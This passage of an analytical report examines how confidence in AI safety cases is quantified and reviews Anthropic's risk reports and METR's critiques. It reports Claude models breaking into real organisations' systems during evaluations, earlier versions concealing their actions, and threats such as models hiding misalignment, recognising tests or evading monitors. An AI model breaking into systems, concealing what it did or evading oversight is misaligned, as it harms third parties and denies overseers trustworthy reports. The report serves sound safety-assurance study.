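| 100 | 0.6% | 0% | 99.95% |

The seven-day claim depends on seven elements: the three premises, a side-claim about the evidence for each, and the side-claim about timing. Barrett and colleagues gave these invented probabilities between 60% and 90%. Multiplying them gives a 17% probability that all seven hold. The doubts add up to 150%, so the guaranteed minimum for that probability is zero. Even 95% confidence in this small part of the safety case would require about 99.3% confidence in each element, which they thought would be very hard to achieve, particularly where experts have to predict future events.

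The results are somewhat too pessimistic, because both rules give the probability that every premise is true, and the claim can be true even if a premise is false. For example, if detection takes two days and the revision only three, the model still goes offline within a week. The rules also penalise thoroughness, because an author who splits one vague premise into ten precise ones has ten doubts to add up. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this by raising the result by hand, but that adds another subjective judgement.

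A better remedy would be a second argument that could support the claim by itself, as long as no single mistake would undermine both.

### What the numbers were useful for

The inventors of Assurance 2.0 warn that the final probability means little in absolute terms, and recommend using it to compare versions of an argument. Barrett and colleagues came to agree. They found the numbers hard to justify, but concluded that producing them can improve a safety case because assessors have to state every premise, look for doubts about it, and decide which doubts matter most.

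In the seven-day example, refuting the defeater about slow detection would raise overall confidence from 17% to 25%, while refuting the one about the shutdown protocol would raise it only to 20%. Barrett and colleagues decide which defeater to investigate first by adding the gain in confidence to the probability that the defeater is correct, then dividing by the effort of investigating it. With equal weights and invented inputs, slow detection scores 1.38 and the shutdown protocol 0.85.

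However, the gain in confidence has almost no effect on these scores, which would be 1.25 and 0.81 without it. A team that cares about the gain would have to give it much more weight. Barrett and colleagues advise testing how sensitive the ranking is to the weights.

### A panel of fifty simulated experts

One way to get the probabilities is the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues had no access to human experts, so they used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now long out of date. Each instance played one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. The panel stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final estimate was an average weighted toward instances whose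 answers changed little between rounds.

The panel was tested on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended and with answers known by the time of the test. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. The humans had an advantage because they made their forecasts just before each question closed and could draw on months of more recent news.

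This is promising, but good calibration is not enough for a safety case. If 40% of the questions turn out to be "yes", a forecaster who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish sound premises from doubtful ones. The panel also gave less extreme probabilities than the humans did, which is a problem because an argument with seven elements needs a probability of 99.3% for each element.

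Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely eight defeaters from the original template were to be correct. The panel put seven of them between 62% and 73%, including the worries that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down (67%) and that serious attacks may stay undisclosed (69%). It put the eighth, that models may scheme and bypass fine-tuning, at 19%. Barrett and colleagues expect further work on the safety case to resolve or reduce most of these defeaters.

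Ten repetitions gave similar estimates, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points, which makes the figures easier for an outside reviewer to reproduce. But the experts were all copies of one model and probably shared its errors, as panels of language-model judges do. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they were right. Their disagreement may be more informative, because the panel's answers to the Metaculus questions tended to vary more when it was wrong, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

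### Doubt about the argument as a floor on risk

A small doubt about the argument can outweigh a very low failure bound. Let b be the bound if the argument is sound, d the probability that the argument is unsound, and h the failure probability if it is unsound. Then

overall failure probability ≤ (1 − d)·b + d·h

Suppose a developer argues that the coding agent's failure probability is at most 10^-6 per query, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the agent could fail on one query in 100. The overall failure probability is then 0.99 × 10^-6 + 0.01 × 10^-2, or about 10^-4. This is a hundred times the developer's bound, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is unsound.

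| Chance that the argument is unsound | Overall figure if the bound is 10^-4 | If the bound is 10^-6 | If the bound is 10^-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 × 10^-3 | 1.0 × 10^-3 | 1.0 × 10^-3 |
| 1% | 2.0 × 10^-4 | 1.0 × 10^-4 | 1.0 × 10^-4 |
| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10^-4 | 1.1 × 10^-5 | 1.0 × 10^-5 |
| 0.01% | 1.0 × 10^-4 | 2.0 × 10^-6 | 1.0 × 10^-6 |

If there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, tightening the bound from 10^-6 to 10^-9 barely changes the overall risk figure. A developer may do better with a weaker claim that is easier to support. A bound of 10^-4 with a 0.1% chance of a wrong argument gives an overall figure about nine times lower than a bound of 10^-6 with a 1% chance.

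The developer can also reduce h with a simple test that doesn't depend on the main argument. If the agent handles 30,000 queries without a failure, its failure probability is at most 10^-4 at 95% confidence. Using that bound for h lowers the overall figure to about 2 × 10^-6, even though the doubt about the argument is still 1%. This works only if the flaw in the argument doesn't also affect the test. If the flaw is that the model recognises tests, the 30,000 queries provide no evidence about h.

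Doubt about the argument matters even more for a whole deployment. The coding-agent company accepts at most a 1% chance of losing customer data during its pilot of one million queries. If the argument is unsound and the agent fails on one query in 100, a loss during the pilot is practically certain. A 1% chance that the argument is unsound therefore uses up the entire allowance, however low the bound is.

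The value of h is itself uncertain. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a "chain of confidence", in which assessors ask how wrong they might be, then how wrong that answer might be, and so on. Suppose they are 99% sure that the failure probability is at most 10^-6, 99.9% sure that it is at most 10^-4, and 99.99% sure that it is at most 10^-2. In the worst case, the overall failure probability is 1.1 × 10^-4. About nine-tenths of this comes from the remaining 0.01%, where the worst case is certain failure. Conservative Bayesian inference treats remaining doubt in a similarly pessimistic way.

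### Methods that give implausible answers

Engineers have been proposing ways to calculate confidence in safety arguments since the 1990s. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve of them for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016) and published a journal version in 2017. Most of the twelve used either Bayesian networks, which calculate the probability of each claim from the claims it depends on, or Dempster–Shafer theory, which represents uncertainty separately from disbelief.

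The inventors usually supported a technique with a single example whose answer looked reasonable. Only two of the twelve techniques had any empirical assessment. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples for ten techniques, then looked for cases where the same technique gave an implausible answer, and found them for nine.

One of the techniques calculates confidence that a program's computation is correct as a weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in a proof that the program meets that specification. With equal weights, very low confidence in the specification and very high confidence in the proof average out to moderate confidence. But even a perfect proof that the program meets a wrong specification does little to show that the computation is correct.

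Counterexamples do not show that a technique is worse on average than unaided judgement. Graydon and Holloway reply that inventors need controlled experiments or historical studies to claim an advantage, and that until then the "seductive appearance of computational rigor" could mislead decision-makers. Many practitioners share their doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews in which 13 of 19 people who work on safety cases had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

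In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2026) present a new method that they say avoids these counterexamples. It accounts for how far premises depend on one another and uses Fréchet bounds, which, like the 75% minimum in the five-premise example, hold for any degree of dependence. Avoiding known counterexamples is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the resulting probabilities are accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby still rely mainly on logical soundness and the search for defeaters, and recommend the calculation as an additional tool.

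### Safety cases written to reach a conclusion

No formula can make up for an author's failure to seriously consider that the system might be unsafe. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that a safety case can degenerate into a bureaucratic paper exercise, and they cite the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. An author who assumes the system is safe can easily write a circular argument. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a test cited as proof that a model lacks an ability, when the test's designers had assumed that AI systems lack it. Assessors who miss the circularity could give each step of the argument a high probability.

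Bias can also be less obvious. According to *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015), research shows that writing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible. For instance, a developer who expects a model to be harmless might choose a test that is too hard to reveal its abilities.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has objected to safety cases for frontier AI on similar grounds. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), he thinks they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. The worry is reasonable, because having to argue that a system is safe gives someone an incentive to reason one-sidedly. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case brings together evidence about risks throughout development. This answers only part of the objection,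 since the developer still wants approval at the end.

Feakins and colleagues' main criticism is that AI safety cases start too late. In the approach that Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024, the developer argues that a finished model is safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not merely because they didn't crash in tests. They also criticize the template that Barrett and colleagues used because it supports its claim about new types of attack with evidence but no argument.

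They want the safety case to begin with development and continue until the developer retires the system. The developer identifies hazards, eliminates those it can, and reduces the likelihood or severity of the rest. A named risk owner decides whether to accept what remains, and a hazard log records the work. To deal with a model's knowledge of chemical or biological weapons, for example, the developer might change the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and add safeguards for the requests that still get through. Feakins and colleagues set out such an argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used type of diagram, with separate branches for development, deployment and the period afterwards.

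Starting a safety case earlier could make some premises easier to defend. If the developer removes dangerous material from the training data, it has a reason besides the model's behavior in tests to believe that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. But the proposal gives no probabilities, and Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI. Their example is only an illustration, so it provides no evidence that such safety cases prevent accidents. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines take a partly similar approach, calling for a safety case before a training run.

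### Track records and challengers

Assessors could keep a record to show that their confidence is justified, as weather forecasters do. A developer would write down the probability it gave each premise and later check whether the premise was true. It would need 59 premises rated 95% likely, all of which turned out true, to show with 95% confidence that such premises are true at least 95% of the time. The equivalent test for premises rated 99.3% likely would take about 430, again all true.

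Few developers will have that many comparable premises, and some premises, such as the claim that monitoring detects every new type of attack, may never be clearly confirmed or refuted. Assessors could build a record on easier questions, like those from Metaculus, but a reviewer would then have to assume that the assessors' judgement is just as good on the premises of a safety case.

The other check is adversarial review. Barrett and colleagues compare it to a trial, in which the defence lawyer isn't impartial but has to face a prosecutor. They propose three rounds, with the author revising the safety case after each:

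1. The team that writes the safety case looks for weaknesses itself, using checklists, searches by language models, and "pre-mortems", in which members imagine that the argument has failed and ask why.
2. Experts from the same company who did not help to write the safety case look for further defeaters.
3. Outside evaluators, government agencies or independent researchers do the same.

Outside reviewers can find serious problems. Barrett and colleagues cite a review of a missile-defence system that discovered a risk of inadvertent launch. Someone involved attributed this partly to the reviewers having no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. But the biases on the two sides can cancel out only if the challengers have enough time, information and independence to match the developer.

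Researchers disagree about whether the challengers should write a competing argument. Clymer and colleagues recommended a separate "risk case", and Bloomfield and Rushby also favour counter-cases. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it.

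A developer could measure how good its challengers are the way it measures a monitor's recall, by planting known flaws in a copy of the safety case. The result would not cover kinds of flaw the developer had not thought to plant.

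## Anthropic's risk reports and their outside reviewers

Since October 2025, Anthropic has been publishing arguments that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and inviting METR to challenge those arguments. It states its conclusions in phrases such as "very low", without giving probabilities.

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the company's first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties it might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. They judged the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the reports had grown to 186 pages and covered three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

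### Eight claims about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has the most formal argument so far. Its misalignment section mainly covers Claude Mythos 5, then the top of the company's range, and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model used internally. The concern is that a model with access to an organisation's systems might tamper with them in a way that makes serious harm more likely later, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic lists eight pathways to such harm and makes eight claims.

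| Claim | What it is about | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability: evading oversight without detection | Strong covert capabilities are unlikely |
| 2 | Tendency: known misalignment | Expected harm is low |
| 3 | Tendency: unknown severe misalignment in most situations | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Tendency: unknown severe misalignment in particular situations | Expected harm is low |
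| 5 | Surroundings: catastrophic harm from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | Likely to be mitigated |
| 6 | Surroundings: catastrophic harm from the misalignment in claim 3 | Somewhat likely to be mitigated |
| 7 | The list of threats | Sufficient |
| 8 | Misalignment that someone engineers deliberately | Risk is low |

For claim 2, Anthropic points to the misbehaviour it has seen, which it considers concerning but not catastrophic, and mostly the result of models trying too hard to finish a task. Anthropic gives four lines of evidence for claim 3: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained a model to be misaligned, an analysis of the training process, and the alignment assessment of the models. The misalignment in the experiments was easy to see, which suggests Anthropic would notice it elsewhere. But the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's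 agents made Anthropic less confident in this line of evidence.

The claims fit into a simple formula. For each kind of misalignment,

expected harm = P(the model has it) × (harm if nothing stops it) × P(nothing stops it)

Anthropic adds up the harm for the three kinds in claims 2 to 4, then adds the harm from pathways it has not listed (claim 7) and from engineered misalignment (claim 8).

Most of the other claims depend on Claim 1, although it isn't a factor in the formula. Anthropic has seen no severe hidden misalignment and infers that there probably is none. That inference is sound only if a model could not hide such misalignment.

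Suppose that experience with earlier models puts the chance of severe hidden misalignment at 10%, and that each of the other three lines of evidence is three times as likely to appear if the model is not severely misaligned as if it is. Together they reduce the chance to about 0.4%. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that claim 1 is false, in which case those three lines are uninformative and the chance of misalignment stays at 10%. The overall chance is then about 1.4%, and nearly three-quarters of that comes from the possibility that claim 1 is false.

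### What a number would have needed

Anthropic may give no probability because the first factor for claim 3 is hard to estimate from a track record. The company would have to count earlier models without severe hidden misalignment, and even 20 of them would only lower the 95% upper bound to 14%. It would also need to know that all 20 were free of such misalignment, which again assumes that models cannot hide it.

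Other parts are easier to measure. A developer can estimate the rate of known misbehaviour by replaying past traffic, as OpenAI does, and can stage failures to test its ability to stop harm. But nobody can sample pathways that nobody has thought of, so a number for claim 7 would have to be a judgement. Outside reviewers had a related difficulty when they examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain about how to interpret it.

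These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure, but words can cover wide ranges. For example, "very unlikely" in claim 3 might mean anything from 1% to 10%, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" in claim 6 anything from 55% to 75%. None of the eight claims estimates the middle factor for this kind of misalignment. In the worst case, where such a model would certainly cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, the chance of a catastrophe would be between 0.25% and 4.5%. A regulator with an acceptance criterion of 1% would approve the model at the low end of that range and reject it at the high end.

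Readers also cannot add up the risks from the three threats or compare one company's "low" with another's. No later event can show that "low" was wrong, whereas two failures in a hundred cases would make a failure bound of 1 in 1,000 hard to defend. A developer could keep words like "low" and give a probability range for each. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this in its reports, where "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10%.

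### From "very low" to "low"

The ratings of misalignment risk changed as follows.

| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| July 2026 | Fable 5, with Opus 5 judged no more concerning | Very low |
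| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |
| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | Low |

Anthropic's April assessment of Mythos Preview described the risk in the same words as before, although the risk had gone up. Anthropic reported that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had in rare cases actively concealed what they did. The company did not think this significantly raised the risk of serious harm. If each rating had come with a probability, readers could have seen how much the risk had increased.

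Anthropic rated Opus 5 by comparing it with Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated 24 July, notes that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new concerning alignment properties. This approach saves a great deal of work when new models come out every few weeks, but an error in the assessment of the first model carries over to every model the developer compares with it.

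Three weeks later, the August report raised the rating to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The August report describes the situation on 15 July, before the Opus 5 card came out, so the rating cannot have risen because the models suddenly got worse in those three weeks. Some of the difference may come from rating more capable models than Fable 5, but most of it probably reflects what Anthropic had learned about events that were already months old.

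The risk report's coverage stopped short of Opus 5, which Anthropic had released before the report appeared. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that a one-month gap between the coverage date and publication would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

In the August report, Anthropic also changed a February rating from "very low" to "low". It did so after finding that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its biological-weapons filters, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. The company expects that there are similar problems it hasn't found.

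A gap like this can matter as much as the quality of the filter. If a filter catches 99% of the dangerous requests it sees, but 1% of all dangerous requests never reach it, about 2% get through instead of 1%. Testing the filter would not reveal the gap, because every test request reaches it.

### Four break-ins during evaluations

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case in September. The same outside partner had built all the evaluations. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions.

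Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed other transcripts in which Claude also had access. In August, while assembling material for METR, staff came across these and found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

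The failure rate changes by a factor of about 2,500 depending on the denominator. If each incident counts as one transcript, four in 481 million is about 8 in a billion, while three in 141,000 is about 2 in 100,000. Most of the 481 million transcripts gave Claude no chance to attack a real system, so the lower rate is nearly irrelevant to an agent that has internet access and a hacking task.

The second search is also weaker evidence than its size suggests. It found all four known incidents, but if those were a random sample of such incidents, the 95% lower bound on its recall is 47%. At that recall, Anthropic would expect the search to have missed four or five more. The reviewer was Claude, which may overlook the same things as the Claude models it was checking.

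The January break-in is the most useful test of the earlier reports because it happened shortly before Anthropic's February assessment of the same model. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 and its February *Risk Report* (2026) both claimed that the model had no dangerous coherent misaligned goals and only limited misalignment in particular contexts. Whether the break-in contradicts this claim depends on what the model believed about the targets. If Claude was convinced that they were simulated, it was doing the exercise it had been given, and the break-in is weak evidence about its goals.

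Anthropic at first took this view, writing in a letter to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, it later walked the letter back. A misconfiguration explains why Claude could reach real systems, but only reading the transcripts can settle what Claude did if it came across signs that they were real.

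The incident does more to weaken the claims about the model's surroundings. A Claude model broke into a real company's system in January, and Anthropic did not know until August. The February reports used experience with earlier models as evidence, but such evidence is only as good as the company's ability to notice when something goes wrong. The absence of known incidents should therefore have counted for less in February than it did, whatever Claude's motives were. By August, the incidents had raised the overall rating by one step.

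The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in its tests of Mythos 5, and in September Anthropic had not yet assessed the transcripts from those tests. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), which is openly hostile to METR, reports that Anthropic engaged METR for eight weeks to investigate the four incidents, with an option to extend.

### What METR accepted and what it disputed

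METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall ratings, but it has often found the published evidence for them too weak.

For the pilot, METR received redacted and unredacted drafts and other material, and it agreed that the risk was very low (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). An internal team at Anthropic wrote a second review. According to Anthropic (2025), the company let both groups read everything it had removed from the public version and asked them whether the removals were appropriate. It then edited the report in response to their comments.

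METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR found the evidence mostly clear but called several of the smaller claims weak. It agreed with the overall conclusion partly because the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March, which METR reviewed separately. METR expected the public report to change accordingly.

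The sharpest criticism was of a different part of the February risk report, which assessed whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and the framing made calibrated answers unlikely. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility of AI speeding up research considerably before it could automate it completely.

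The small sample probably matters more than the miscount. If ten employees answered and all said "no", the 95% upper bound on the share of all staff who would say "yes" is 26%. If only nine had answered, all "no", the bound would be 28%.

METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the "very low" rating based on the original report alone. It accepted the rating because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took Anthropic's planned corrections into account and still found the support inadequate.

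In both reviews, METR relied partly on evidence that did not exist when Anthropic released the model. That is reasonable for judging in hindsight whether the risk was low. But a safety case has to support the decision to deploy, which the developer makes before it has weeks of uneventful use to cite.

The August report received two reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Thezvi summarized METR's verdict as questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low.

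METR had far more access when it reviewed the section on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

This dispute shows that a numerical criterion doesn't settle a question if nobody can measure the quantity well. Anthropic's policy refers to a doubling of the rate of progress from before AI assistance, and in the August report the company judged that it had not reached this threshold. METR found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the year to October 2026 as in the two years before that, and believed that AI was responsible for much of the acceleration. If AI accounts for three-quarters of the increase, it has raised the pace by a factor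 of 1.75, which is below the threshold, but if it accounts for all of the increase, Anthropic has reached the threshold. METR's figures are for October, not July, and use a different baseline, so they don't prove that Anthropic was wrong, but they put the speedup close enough to the threshold that measurement error could change the answer.

### Redactions and embedded evaluators

Readers cannot check METR's estimate of the acceleration. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on it, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

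Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, worsening the risks that METR worries about. This is a serious reason, but withholding the details means that outsiders must also take METR's competence and independence on trust. One sceptic quoted by Mother Jones said that the report "is missing too much".

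METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its reviews, though AI companies have given it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A company can also decide whether to give METR access at all, which is the more difficult problem. Mother Jones compares this arrangement unfavourably with the rigorous independence of bank examiners.

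Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like that of its staff. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR employees may publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only certain categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

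These terms are much better than those of the October review, when the company held a veto. They would also help with the problem that the January incident exposed, because a reviewer with access to the underlying systems might discover transcripts that the company itself forgot to search. A reviewer who works only from a finished report can find mistakes in its reasoning but is unlikely to discover those transcripts.

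Anthropic has also approached Accenture, SecureBio, Faculty and Hugging Face, and plans three tiers of evaluators with different access and publication rights, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Evaluators must not hold shares in Anthropic or take its funding. OpenAI has also said it will let third parties evaluate its models. These arrangements remain voluntary, and neither company has to accept an evaluator's conclusion before deploying a model.

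### What the law asks for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest to requiring a safety case. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed. For each systemic risk, a signatory must estimate the probability and severity of harm. It must also set acceptance criteria beforehand, normally as measurable tiers of capability, and allow a safety margin for the limits of its evidence.

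The Code does not require a failure bound. Estimates may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, and its examples include ratings such as "moderate", so Anthropic's "low" is in an acceptable form. The tiers must be measurable, but a tier can be a level of capability reached on a test, with no estimate of how likely the model is to cause harm. Under the Code, signatories also need independent outside evaluators in many cases, unless they can show that their model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

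Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. An audit requirement doesn't by itself oblige a developer to state a probability, so a developer could in principle submit a rating in words. If the developer has written down in advance which findings would change its rating from "low" to "moderate", the auditor can look for those findings. Otherwise the auditor can confirm that the developer followed its own process, but has no fixed standard for judging whether "low" was right.
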